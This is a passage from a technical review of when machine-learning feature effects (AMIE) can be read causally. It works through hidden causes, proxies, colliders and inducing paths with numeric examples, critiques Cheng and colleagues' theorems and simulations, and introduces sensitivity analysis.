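The lasso did slightly better with 100 cases, perhaps because splitting such a small sample leaves little data to train on. Double machine learning did better with 500 or more. Its advantage was small in graphs with 50 nodes, where it scored 0.66 and the lasso 0.63.

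The paper also applies the method to hospital records of suspected COVID-19 cases, where the most frequently selected features include age, arterial lactic acid and promyelocytes, a type of immature blood cell. The paper doesn't present these results as confirmation of the method, since the true causes are unknown. Infection can also change a patient's blood, so some of these features may be descendants of the outcome, which the method does not allow.

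Quinzan and colleagues tested their method on four published networks with known direct causes. They report that it found every direct cause and selected very few other features. If it found them all, every error was a false positive, and the number of errors can be calculated from the accuracy.

| Network | Features tested | Accuracy | False positives implied | Most direct causes of any variable |
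|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDES | 222 | 0.973 | 6 | 6 |
| ARTH150 | 106 | 0.915 | 9 | 6 |
| ALARM | 36 | 0.833 | 6 | 4 |
| MEHRA | 23 | 0.74 | 6 | 13 |

In ANDES, ARTH150 and ALARM, at least half of the selected features were therefore not direct causes. A method that selected nothing would have been at least as accurate in these three networks, because so few of the features are direct causes. The results are good evidence that the test can narrow a long list of features without losing the direct causes, but weak evidence that any particular feature it selects is a direct cause.

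The method did better on records of 25 microorganisms from plant leaves. Quinzan and colleagues picked 10 of these at random and constructed an outcome from them. With 625 observations, the test found most of the 10 when the outcome was a linear function of them and fewer when it was not. The false positive rate was low in both cases.

Both tests allow features to share hidden causes with each other, but not with the outcome. Quinzan and colleagues show why with two systems that produce identical data. In one, Y is a copy of X, so X is its direct cause. In the other, neither variable affects the other, but their background factors are perfectly correlated, so the two are always equal. We couldn't tell which system is real with any amount of data or any improvement to the model.

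## Three ways an unobserved cause enters the model

Most datasets leave out some direct causes of the outcome. How a missing cause alters the average model intervention effect (AMIE) depends on its connections to the recorded features. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three cases, where U is an unobserved direct cause of the outcome Y:

- If an observed feature X affects U, so that X → U → Y, then X is an activator of U.
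- If U affects an observed feature X, so that X ← U → Y, then X is a proxy for U.
- If none of the features is a parent or child of U, then U is a standalone cause.

Theorem 2 keeps three assumptions from Theorem 1: faithfulness, an exact model, and no features that are descendants of the outcome. It allows unobserved variables as long as none is a standalone cause. Under these conditions, every observed direct cause, activator and proxy has a non-zero AMIE.

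The proof resembles the earlier one. Only conditioning on U could block the path X → U → Y or X ← U → Y, and an analyst can't do that if she hasn't recorded U. X and Y therefore remain dependent given all the other features, so an exact model has a non-zero model intervention effect (MIE) for X in at least some cases. As in Theorem 1, the final step has a gap, because some non-zero MIEs don't guarantee a non-zero mean when positive and negative effects can cancel.

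Some features that Theorem 2 doesn't cover have a non-zero AMIE, because the model holds colliders fixed. Even among the features the theorem does cover, a non-zero AMIE doesn't show whether a feature is a direct cause, an activator or a proxy. Someone who wants to change the outcome needs to know which it is, because changing a feature that is only a proxy has no effect on the outcome.

### Asthma as an activator

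Asthma was an activator in the pneumonia study behind Zhao and Hastie's earlier example. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They trained eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The data had 46 features, including age, asthma, breathing rate and blood tests.

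*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned if-then rules from one of the project's pneumonia datasets and produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. These patients usually received intensive care, which was so effective that it lowered their risk of dying below that of the general population.

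The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns a network might contain, for instance about pregnant women. So they chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct the error by changing one weight.

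Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on the 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

The features did not include treatment, so intensive care was an unobserved cause of survival with an observed parent, asthma. Suppose the risk of death is

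risk = 0.15 − 0.10 × care + 0.02 × asthma

where care is 1 for patients in intensive care and 0 for others. Hospitals give intensive care to 90% of patients with asthma and 30% of the rest. These figures are invented.

| Who receives intensive care | Risk with asthma | Risk without asthma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with asthma, 30% without | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Everyone | 0.07 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
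| Nobody | 0.17 | 0.15 | +0.02 |

An exact model with asthma as its only input has an MIE of −0.04, the sum of +0.02 from asthma itself and −0.06 from the extra care. The −0.06 is the effect of care, −0.10, times the 60-point difference in how often patients with and without asthma receive it. With care as a second input, the MIE for asthma would be +0.02.

The prediction of 0.08 is correct for asthma patients who receive the usual care. But if a hospital used the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 0.10, it would send these patients home, and their risk would rise to 0.17.

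Correcting the weight for asthma would solve only part of this problem. If the researchers changed it from −0.04 to +0.02, the model would predict 0.14 for asthma patients, which is still too low for someone at home. The prediction of 0.12 for the other patients is also too low, because 30% of them received intensive care.

Cooper and colleagues were aware of this difficulty and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the same warning about the rules they learned from the same records. Neither study could check the assumption, because every patient in the data was in hospital. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to assign severely ill patients to home treatment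 at random, and planned to use records that included patients treated at home.

### Direct relative to what

Asthma can be called a direct cause even though most of its effect passes through intensive care. As the example of swimmers and drownings showed, whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. The philosopher James Woodward therefore defines direct causes relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y with respect to the set if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed.

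If the only variables are asthma and death, asthma is a direct cause of death, with an effect of −0.04. If care is also included, asthma's direct effect is +0.02. If asthma affected death only through care, it would be a direct cause in the smaller set of variables but not in the larger one.

The corresponding operation on causal graphs, latent projection, removes the hidden variables. *Variable elimination, graph reduction and efficient g-formula* (2022) credits it to Verma and Pearl (1990). If a chain of arrows leads from one observed variable to another and every variable in between is hidden, the projected graph has an arrow from the first to the second. The chain from asthma through care to death becomes an arrow from asthma to death.

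An activator is therefore an ordinary direct cause in the graph of the observed variables. If nothing confounds it, its MIE is the causal effect on the outcome of changing it while holding the other recorded features fixed and letting the unrecorded ones respond. In the earlier blood pressure system, exercise becomes an activator when the model leaves out weight.

But an effect that passes through a hidden variable can change without any sign of it in the features. If hospitals began giving intensive care to 30% of patients, with or without asthma, the effect of asthma would change from −0.04 to +0.02. The old model would still show −0.04 until someone retrained it.

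### Proxies as substitutes

The pneumonia records may contain proxies for care as well as activators. They give each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, by which time treatment could have affected some test results. Such a result would help predict survival by indicating what care the patient had received, even if the result had no effect on survival.

A barometer is a simpler example of a proxy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. If an experimenter set the needle at random, the correlation would disappear.

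Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days. A storm follows on 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others, and the barometer is right 90% of the time. A model that has only the reading as an input predicts

- 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 when the reading is low
- 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 when it is high.

The AMIE of a low reading is therefore 0.40. This is the correct difference between the forecasts, but moving the needle by hand has no effect, as with the ice cream sales.

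Cheng and colleagues nevertheless consider both activators and proxies "suitable substitutes" for the unobserved causes when explaining a model. This view has some merit. A meteorologist who sees a large AMIE for the barometer can infer that the model relies on air pressure, even though no column records it. An explanation that gave the barometer a score of zero because it causes nothing would hide the model's main source of information. Cheng and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Jung and colleagues (2022), who score features by the effects of interventions. That method does not cover proxies, because its theorem cannot identify their effects on the outcome.

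However, a proxy is no substitute for the cause when someone is deciding what to do. Fixing a barometer's needle at "fair" would not prevent a storm. The meteorologist draws the right conclusion only because she already knows how a barometer works. A biologist who finds that a gene has a large AMIE for a disease may not know whether the gene contributes to the disease or merely responds to something else that does. She may have hoped to learn this from the AMIE, but it is non-zero in both cases.

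A proxy's AMIE depends on how accurate the proxy is and how many other proxies the model has, so it does not measure the importance of the hidden cause. Suppose low pressure always raises the probability of a storm by 0.50. If the barometer were right only 70% of the time, its AMIE would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. If the model had two barometers that were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated errors, each would have an AMIE of 0.24.

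### A real cause with the wrong sign

A feature can be both a direct cause of the outcome and a proxy for another cause. Suppose a treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.1, while severe illness lowers it by 0.4:

P(recovery) = 0.5 + 0.1 × treatment − 0.4 × severe

Half the patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of them and only 20% of the others, but nobody records severity. For 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

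| Illness | Treated | Patients | Recoveries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Severe | No | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Mild | No | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |

Of the 500 treated patients, 140 (28%) recover, compared with 210 (42%) of the 500 untreated patients. An exact model with treatment as its only input therefore has an MIE of −0.14, although the treatment raises the probability of recovery by 0.10 in both severe and mild cases.

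The example satisfies Theorem 2, which requires only a non-zero AMIE, and the treatment is indeed a direct cause. But a doctor who relied on the AMIE's sign would withhold a treatment that works.

If c is the amount by which severe illness lowers the probability of recovery, the model's effect is

0.1 − 0.6 × c

because severe illness is 60 percentage points more common among treated patients. When c is 0.1, the model's effect is 0.04, which has the right sign but is less than half the true effect. When c is one sixth, the effect is zero and the treatment appears useless. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation, but not values of c close to one sixth. If the hidden condition raised the probability of recovery by 0.2 instead of lowering it, the model would show 0.22, more than twice the true effect.

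Li and colleagues suggested that some bias may be tolerable when only the direction of an effect matters. That is reasonable if the hidden causes are weak or only loosely related to the feature. In this example, the bias is larger than the effect. More data would not reduce the bias, because the model already reproduces the true probabilities.

### Standalone causes

Cheng and colleagues argue that the AMIE cannot be read causally when the outcome has standalone unobserved causes, because the model lacks complete information about how the outcome arises. They add that such a model will be inaccurate, and advise against using the AMIE to explain it.

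This is too pessimistic if the hidden cause is unrelated to the features. Suppose the features x and a hidden cause U together include every direct cause of the outcome. The probability that an exact model reproduces is

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

If U is unrelated to the features, P(u | x) equals P(u), and therefore

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u) = P(y | do(x))

The last step follows from Li and colleagues' result about direct causes. U then acts as noise, which makes the model's predictions for individual cases less certain, but the model's MIEs still equal the controlled direct effects, averaged over the values of U.

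In the treatment example, suppose doctors decide whom to treat by tossing a coin. Severity is now a standalone cause, and its influence on recovery is as large as before. Half of each group is severely ill, so 40% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients recover. The model's effect is +0.10, which is correct.

The model in this case gives the correct effect of treatment, but it is no more accurate than the confounded model, which gets the sign wrong. In both cases, 35% of patients recover, and the predicted probability of recovery is below 0.5 with or without treatment. The best forecast is therefore "no recovery" for every patient, which is right 65% of the time.

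Standalone causes do not always make a causal reading impossible. If they did, Theorem 1 would apply only to outcomes that the features determine completely. Pearl's background factors represent such causes, and randomised experiments, such as the one with letters to Michigan voters, work despite them.

A standalone cause can still hide an effect by reversing it in some cases. In the earlier two-coin example, suppose the second coin is missing from the data. The model then predicts ½ whether the first coin lands heads or tails, so every MIE is zero and averaging their squares doesn't reveal the effect either. This exact cancellation violates faithfulness. In less extreme cases, the MIE is an average over people with the same observed features, some of whom may respond in the opposite way.

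### Standalone causes that confound

The definition of a standalone cause also covers some that aren't harmless. Suppose damp housing causes asthma attacks. Poverty makes people more likely to live in damp housing and more likely to drive an old car. The dataset records the age of the car and the asthma attacks, but not poverty or damp:

old car ← poverty → damp housing → asthma attacks

Damp housing has no parent or child among the observed features, so it counts as a standalone cause. But poverty links it to the age of the car. Drivers of old cars have more asthma attacks, so an exact model gives the car's age a non-zero MIE, even though replacing the car would not prevent any attacks.

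Unobserved indirect causes add nothing to a prediction once the direct causes are known, so Cheng and colleagues leave them out of their classification. But here the direct cause isn't one of the model's features, and poverty, though only an indirect cause of the attacks, still creates an association between them and the car.

*Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) offers a way to separate the two situations. It shows that we can treat every hidden variable as parentless without changing what the graph implies for the observed ones. To do this, we draw an arrow from each of the hidden variable's parents to each of its children, then delete the arrows into the hidden variable. In the example, we add an arrow from poverty to asthma attacks and delete the one from poverty to damp housing. Damp housing keeps its arrow to asthma attacks.

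*The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025) adds that a parentless hidden variable is redundant if another one has all the same children. Damp housing affects only the attacks, and poverty now affects both the attacks and the car, so we can remove damp housing. The remaining graph is

old car ← poverty → asthma attacks

and the car is plainly a proxy for poverty.

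After this rewriting, a hidden cause that affects only the outcome is noise, and one that also affects a feature is a confounder. An activator's hidden variable can be either. Once asthma has its own arrow to death, the part of care that asthma does not explain is noise, unless it also affects another recorded feature, such as a test result. For an MIE, the relevant fact is whether the hidden influences on the outcome are related to the features. The absence of an arrow between a hidden cause and the features is not enough to determine this.

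### The experiment with standalone causes

Cheng and colleagues tested the risk on simulated graphs with four edges per node, adding two, four or six standalone causes of the outcome. The table gives their results for graphs with 40 nodes. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that were correct, and recovery appears to be the percentage of direct causes that had a non-zero AMIE.

| Hidden causes | Accuracy, logistic regression | Recovery, logistic regression | Accuracy, random forest | Recovery, random forest |
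|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 80.5 | 85.7 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| 6 | 65.0 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 |

In the earlier experiment without hidden variables, the corresponding recovery scores were 92.9% and 97.0%. The decline is similar for 60 and 80 nodes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a causal interpretation becomes highly uncertain as the number of standalone causes grows.

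However, they describe each hidden variable only as U → Y. If that arrow is its only connection, the variable is noise and can't bias the features' effects. With unlimited data, an exact model should still give almost every observed direct cause a non-zero AMIE, so the decline would have to come from estimation or the scoring.

Noise makes small effects harder to detect. Suppose a feature is present in half of 10,000 cases and unrelated to the other features. If the model predicts the outcome with 95% accuracy, giving each case a probability near 0.95 or 0.05, the standard error of the feature's AMIE is about 0.004. If hidden causes reduce the accuracy to 65%, with probabilities near 0.65 or 0.35, the standard error is about 0.010. A test at the 5% level would usually detect an effect of 0.015 in the first model, where it is more than three standard errors from zero, but would often miss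 it in the second, where it is less than two.

The result also depends on the unstated cut-off for a "non-zero" effect. When an outcome has more causes, each one can have a smaller effect on its probability, so a fixed cut-off would exclude more of them even if the model estimated every effect perfectly.

The scoring might also lower recovery if Cheng and colleagues included the hidden causes in the list of true causes. These are direct causes of the outcome, but no method can select them because they are not among the features, so each would count as a miss. The reported figures make it unlikely that the list included them. If every possible arrow is equally likely, the last node in a graph with four edges per node has about eight parents. Adding two, four or six hidden causes to these eight would limit recovery to about 80%, 67% or 57%, and all the reported averages are higher.

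The averages are uncertain. The standard deviations for recovery in these graphs are about 21 to 30 percentage points, compared with 6 to 9 for most results in the first experiment. If this experiment also used 30 datasets per setting, the fall from 82.9% to 70.4% for logistic regression is only about twice its standard error. The same decline appears for both models and all three graph sizes, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

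Estimation noise and the cut-off are therefore the most likely explanations, but confounding is still possible if some of the hidden variables were related to the features in ways the description omits. Recovery is also a poor measure of confounding, because a confounded feature can have a large AMIE with the wrong sign and still count as a success. A better test would compare each estimated effect with the true one as the datasets grow, since errors due to noise would shrink towards zero, unlike those due to confounding.

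## Features that look like causes because the model holds a collider fixed

A feature can have a non-zero effect even if it is unrelated to the outcome and to every cause of the outcome. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their coats on an exact scale. It records the reading and the weight of the coat, but not body weight, and each kilogram of body weight adds 0.5 to blood pressure. People of every size wear similar coats, so the weight of a patient's coat alone does not help to predict her blood pressure. But the best prediction from both records is a constant plus

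0.5 × (reading − coat)

so it falls by 0.5 for each kilogram added to the coat. The prediction is correct, because a patient with the same reading and a heavier coat must have a lighter body. But changing into a heavier coat would not lower anyone's blood pressure.

The reading is a collider between the coat and body weight:

coat → reading ← body weight → blood pressure

When an analyst changes the coat in the model, the reading stays fixed. Holding this collider fixed makes its causes, the coat and body weight, dependent, as with the bell and the two coins. The coat is then associated with blood pressure through body weight.

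### A case with yes/no features

The general pattern is Xⱼ → Xᵢ ← U → Y, where U is unobserved. Xᵢ is a proxy for U, and Xⱼ is another cause of the proxy. For example, hay fever and a cold virus can both give someone a runny nose, but only the virus keeps people off work the next day:

hay fever → runny nose ← virus → off work

Suppose half of all people have hay fever and half have the virus, independently of each other. A runny nose has a probability of 0.9 in people with either condition and 0.1 in people with neither. The probability of being off work is 0.9 with the virus and 0.1 without it. Nobody records the virus. In 1,000 people, one would expect:

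| Runny nose | Hay fever | People | Off work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 225 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 250 | 205 | 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 250 | 45 | 0.18 |

Of the 500 people with hay fever, 250 are off work, and so are 250 of the 500 people without it. Hay fever and absence are therefore independent. But among people with a runny nose, an exact model predicts a probability of absence that is 0.32 lower for those with hay fever. Someone with a runny nose and no hay fever has a 90% chance of having the virus. The chance is only 50% for someone who also has hay fever, because hay fever could also explain the runny nose.

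Among people without a runny nose, the effect is +0.32. A clear nose is good evidence against the virus in someone without hay fever. In someone with hay fever it is no evidence at all, because in this example she has the same 10% chance of a clear nose with or without the virus. Since 70% of people have a runny nose, the average model intervention effect (AMIE) of hay fever is

0.7 × (−0.32) + 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.128

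Averaging absolute values, which repaired Theorem 1, increases this false positive to 0.32. Removing the runny nose from the model would reduce the effect of hay fever to zero, but the model would then have no information about the virus.

Randomising the feature does not prevent the problem. Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, describe a patient who receives two randomised treatments in succession, each followed by an outcome. The first treatment does not affect the second outcome, but the patient's unrecorded health affects both outcomes:

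first treatment → first outcome ← health → second outcome ← second treatment

A model that predicts the second outcome from the other three recorded variables holds the first outcome fixed, so it shows an effect of the first treatment. Richardson and Spirtes point out that a conventional analysis, which considers only causal graphs of the recorded variables, would make the same mistake. With enough data, it would add an arrow from the first treatment to the second outcome.

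### The three cases in Theorem 3

Cheng and colleagues deal with such features in Theorem 3, which has the same assumptions as Theorem 2. Suppose a feature Xⱼ has a non-zero AMIE but is not a direct cause, an activator or a proxy. According to the theorem, at least one of these statements is then true:

1. Xⱼ is a parent of a proxy, as hay fever is a parent of a runny nose.
2. Xⱼ shares an unobserved ancestor with a proxy. Itchy eyes would be an example if the data recorded them instead of hay fever.
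3. An inducing path or a relaxed inducing path connects Xⱼ and Y.

On an inducing path, every observed variable between the two ends is both a collider and an ancestor of Y. A relaxed inducing path differs only in that the variable next to Y, which shares an unobserved ancestor with Y, is not an ancestor of Y.

Suppose a charity awards university scholarships by lottery to half of all applicants. A scholarship makes a degree more likely, and so does ability, which nobody records. The degree and ability both raise the chance of a high income:

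scholarship → degree ← ability → high income
degree → high income

The first line is an inducing path from scholarship to income because the only observed variable between its ends, the degree, is a collider on the path and also causes income, as the arrow in the second line shows.

Let half of the applicants have high ability, and let the probability of a degree be 0.9 for those with a scholarship or high ability and 0.1 for the rest. The probability of a high income is

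0.1 + 0.2 × degree + 0.6 × ability

A scholarship raises the probability of a degree from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the probability of a high income by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. It has no direct effect on income. Among graduates, 90% of those without a scholarship have high ability, compared with 50% of those with one. High ability raises the probability of a high income by 0.6, so in an exact model with the scholarship and the degree as inputs, the scholarship's effect is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.24 for graduates and +0.24 for non-graduates. The AMIE is −0.096, so the scholarship looks like a direct cause of lower income, although it raises income indirectly.

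The hay fever path is a relaxed inducing path because the runny nose is next to the outcome and does not affect it, so the path belongs to both case 1 and case 3. Every example of case 1 also belongs to case 3, because the proxy is a collider next to Y. The path is inducing if the proxy is an ancestor of Y, and relaxed inducing otherwise. Examples of case 2 also belong to case 3 when only hidden variables lie between Xⱼ and the proxy. Cheng and colleagues probably intended case 3 to be narrower, since in each of their diagrams of case 3, one of the colliders is also a cause of Y.

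The list of cases is also incomplete. Consider this longer path, where U₁ and U₂ are unobserved and neither A nor B affects Y:

Xⱼ → A ← U₁ → B ← U₂ → Y

Holding A and B fixed opens the whole path, so Xⱼ and Y are dependent given the other features. But A is not a proxy for a direct cause of Y, because U₁ does not affect Y. Xⱼ also shares no unobserved ancestor with B, the only such proxy. The path is not even relaxed inducing, because A is neither next to Y nor an ancestor of Y.

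If each step has the same probabilities as in the hay fever example, the model intervention effect (MIE) of Xⱼ ranges from −0.15 to +0.10, depending on A and B. These effects nearly cancel, but the AMIE is still nonzero, at about 0.005, which makes this a counterexample to the theorem. The published proof shows that each of the three cases makes Xⱼ and Y dependent given the other features, but not that these are the only cases that do.

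### A rule for all of these paths

A simpler rule covers every case. It uses mixed graphs, which contain two-headed arrows as well as ordinary ones. Latent projection turned the chain from asthma through intensive care to death into a single arrow. It also turns a hidden common cause of A and B into A ↔ B, whether that cause affects them directly or through other hidden variables.

*Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) explains that mixed graphs help when an analyst doesn't know how many hidden variables exist, because there is only a finite number of mixed graphs to consider, but a potentially infinite number of causal graphs.

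*Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, 2003) applies m-separation, an extension of d-separation, to these graphs. *A factorization criterion for acyclic directed mixed graphs* (Richardson, 2009) defines a collider as any variable on a path with arrowheads pointing into it from both sides, whether the arrows have one head or two. The rules for when a path is open are otherwise the same as in d-separation.

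For an MIE, the conditioning set Z contains every feature except Xⱼ, so it includes every variable between Xⱼ and Y on any path. Conditioning on Z therefore blocks any path with a non-collider between its ends and leaves all other paths open. Richardson and Spirtes call a path whose intermediate variables are all colliders a collider path, and a single arrow counts as one because it has no intermediate variables. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, Xⱼ and Y are dependent given all the other features if and only if a collider path joins them.

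If Y has no observed descendants, every arrow at Y points into it. The collider paths then have these forms:

| Path | Position of Xⱼ |
|---|---|
| Xⱼ → Y | Direct cause or activator |
| Xⱼ ↔ Y | Has a hidden common cause with Y, as a proxy does |
| Xⱼ → Xᵢ ↔ Y | Parent of a proxy |
| Xⱼ ↔ Xᵢ ↔ Y | Has a hidden common cause with a proxy |
| Xⱼ → A ↔ B ↔ Y, and longer paths | Linked to Y through a chain of hidden common causes |

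The rule also covers standalone causes that confound, which Theorem 3 excludes. The earlier example of damp housing becomes old car ↔ asthma attacks.

Research on Markov blankets gives the same result in different terms. The district of Y is Y itself plus every variable that can be reached from it through two-headed arrows alone. *Sparse Nested Markov models with Log-linear Parameters* (2013) states that the Markov blanket of a variable without children consists of the rest of its district and the district's parents. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, proves a version for outcomes with children, where the blanket also includes the children's districts and the parents of those districts. *Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) and *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) credit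 the result for a related type of mixed graph to Richardson's 2003 paper and to Pellet and Elisseeff.

One hidden variable can produce many false positives. If an unrecorded illness affects the outcome and ten test results, all ten results are in the outcome's district. Any recorded feature that affects at least one of them will have a non-zero MIE.

These effects can also change when the causes of the outcome don't. Suppose a nasal spray stops hay fever from causing runny noses but doesn't affect colds. An exact model trained on new data would give hay fever an MIE of zero. Xiang looks for sets of features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same after such interventions, but assumes that the interventions don't act directly on the outcome's district. The spray violates this assumption because the runny nose belongs to that district.

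### Testing for an association with the outcome

Cheng and colleagues propose a test to remove some false positives. Their Theorem 4 states that a feature in case 1 or case 2 is independent of Y when the analyst conditions on nothing, so she can discard any feature that has a non-zero AMIE but no overall association with Y. The test correctly discards hay fever, since half of people are off work whether or not they have it. It would also discard the first treatment in the trial.

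If faithfulness holds and the analyst has enough data, the test never discards a direct cause, an activator or a proxy, because each is associated with Y. Without faithfulness, the test can discard a real cause, such as outdoor temperature in the thermostat example.

The test's main weakness is that a false positive can be associated with the outcome through a second path, Xⱼ → Xₖ → Y. Suppose 80% of people with hay fever and 20% of other people take tablets that make them drowsy. The probability of being off work is now

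0.1 + 0.7 × virus + 0.1 × tablets

Among people with hay fever, 53% are off work, compared with 47% of people without it. Hay fever is associated with absence, so it passes the test. But it affects absence only through the tablets, which are one of the model's inputs. With the tablets and the runny nose held fixed, adding hay fever changes the model's prediction by −0.28 for people with a runny nose and +0.28 for the rest. The AMIE is −0.112, although hay fever has no direct effect on absence and its total effect is +0.06.

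The scholarship also passes the test, without any additional feature. It is a parent of the degree, which is a proxy for ability, so it fits case 1 as Cheng and colleagues define it. But it is associated with income because the degree also causes income, so Theorem 4 is false as stated. The proof covers only the path through the collider, so the theorem must also assume that no other open path joins Xⱼ and Y.

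No other test of independence would show that the scholarship is not a direct cause of income. Richardson and Spirtes prove that two variables remain dependent given every set of the other observed variables exactly when an inducing path joins them. (In their slightly wider definition, each collider may be an ancestor of either end.) The scholarship is associated with income through the degree if an analyst ignores the degree, and through ability if she holds the degree fixed.

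The test is also of little use when most features are connected. In a random graph with 40 nodes, including the outcome as the last node, and four edges per node, about 30 of the 39 features are ancestors of the outcome if every possible arrow is equally likely. Nearly all the others share an ancestor with the outcome, so almost every feature would pass the test.

The way cases are selected can also make a feature pass the test when it isn't a cause. If the records come only from people who visited a clinic with a runny nose, the dataset holds the collider fixed, even if the model does not have it as an input. Among these people, 50% of those with hay fever and 82% of the others are off work, so hay fever passes the test. Richardson and Spirtes allow for this by extending inducing paths to include colliders that influence which cases enter the data. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the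 Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) likewise defines Markov blankets for data with both hidden variables and selection bias.

### Simulations with hidden variables

Cheng and colleagues tested Theorems 2, 3 and 4 on random graphs in which they hid two, four or six randomly chosen variables other than the outcome. They excluded standalone causes and generated 100 graphs for each setting. They compared the features that had non-zero AMIEs with the direct causes, activators and proxies. The table gives the average percentage agreement for graphs with 40 nodes. The first row comes from their earlier experiment without hidden variables.

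| Hidden variables | Logistic regression, 2 edges per node | 4 edges | 6 edges | Random forest, 2 edges per node | 4 edges | 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 85.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| 4 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 88.0 |
| 6 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 96.5 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

With hidden variables, the averages for all three graph sizes range from 83.6% to 99.0%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline from the first experiment to the false positives in case 3. But false positives can't lower recall, which appears to be their measure. If so, the decline must come from direct causes, activators or proxies that the method missed. This is plausible because an inaccurate proxy has a smaller effect than the hidden cause and is therefore easier to miss.

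A separate count is more relevant to false positives. Cheng and colleagues hid four variables and counted the inducing and relaxed inducing paths in 100 random graphs for each setting:

| Nodes | 2 edges per node | 4 edges per node | 6 edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 60 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 80 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

They conclude that case 3 is uncommon, so the AMIE has a low risk of false positives. However, these numbers are much lower than their definitions suggest. If every possible arrow is equally likely in a graph with 40 nodes and four edges per node, each feature has about a 0.2 probability of being a direct cause of the outcome. Four hidden variables would then include at least one direct cause in about 60% of graphs. Most hidden direct causes would have an observed child, and most of those children would have other parents. Nearly half of the graphs, rather than a tenth,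 should therefore have an inducing or relaxed inducing path.

Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they placed the arrows or counted the paths. They may have left out paths that belong to cases 1 and 2, or their graphs may have differed from those in this calculation. Either way, their count is weak evidence that false positives are rare.

The decline from 40 to 80 nodes is also partly a result of the design. Both graph sizes have four hidden variables, so the hidden share falls from a tenth of the nodes to a twentieth. With four edges per node, each feature is also half as likely to be a direct cause in the larger graphs, so the chance of hiding at least one direct cause falls from about 60% to 35%. A dataset with more features is not safer if it also has more hidden variables.

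### From random graphs to real data

In these random graphs, hidden variables are few and have no more connections than other variables. Real data are often different. In hospital records, for example, the severity of an illness may not be recorded, even though it affects most test results, the choice of treatment and survival. Many features are then in the outcome's district. Age, other illnesses and earlier treatments also affect test results, so the model can give them non-zero effects even if they don't directly affect survival.

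A count based on realistic networks would therefore be more informative. In the Insurance network that Cheng and colleagues use in another experiment, the value of a car affects both the risk of theft and the cost of a claim. Anti-theft devices affect the risk of theft but have no direct effect on the cost. If the data did not include the car's value, there would be an inducing path:

anti-theft device → theft ← car value → cost

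Theft is a collider on this path and a direct cause of the cost, so the device could pass the test in Theorem 4 and look like a direct cause. The size of its apparent effect would depend on how uncertain the car's value still is. If the car's make, age and mileage already indicate its value closely, learning that a stolen car had an anti-theft device adds little information about that value, and the apparent effect will be small.

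## What can still be concluded when features may be missing

An analyst who suspects her data is missing a cause can seldom confirm it from the data alone. But she can calculate how strong the missing cause would have to be to overturn her result. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, a treatment raised the probability of recovery by 0.10, but an exact model showed an effect of −0.14. A short derivation explains the gap. Suppose the outcome Y depends on the treatment D, which is 1 or 0, and on a hidden variable U:

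Y = a + τD + γU + noise

Here τ is the effect of the treatment and γ is the effect of U. The noise averages zero in both groups, so subtracting the mean outcome of the untreated from that of the treated gives

difference in mean Y = τ + γ × (difference in mean U)

The last term is the omitted-variable bias. Severe illness lowers the probability of recovery by 0.4, and 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The bias is therefore −0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.24, and 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) traces the formula to work by Cochran in 1938. The formula still holds in a linear model with other inputs, once the analyst removes from D, Y and U whatever those inputs explain.

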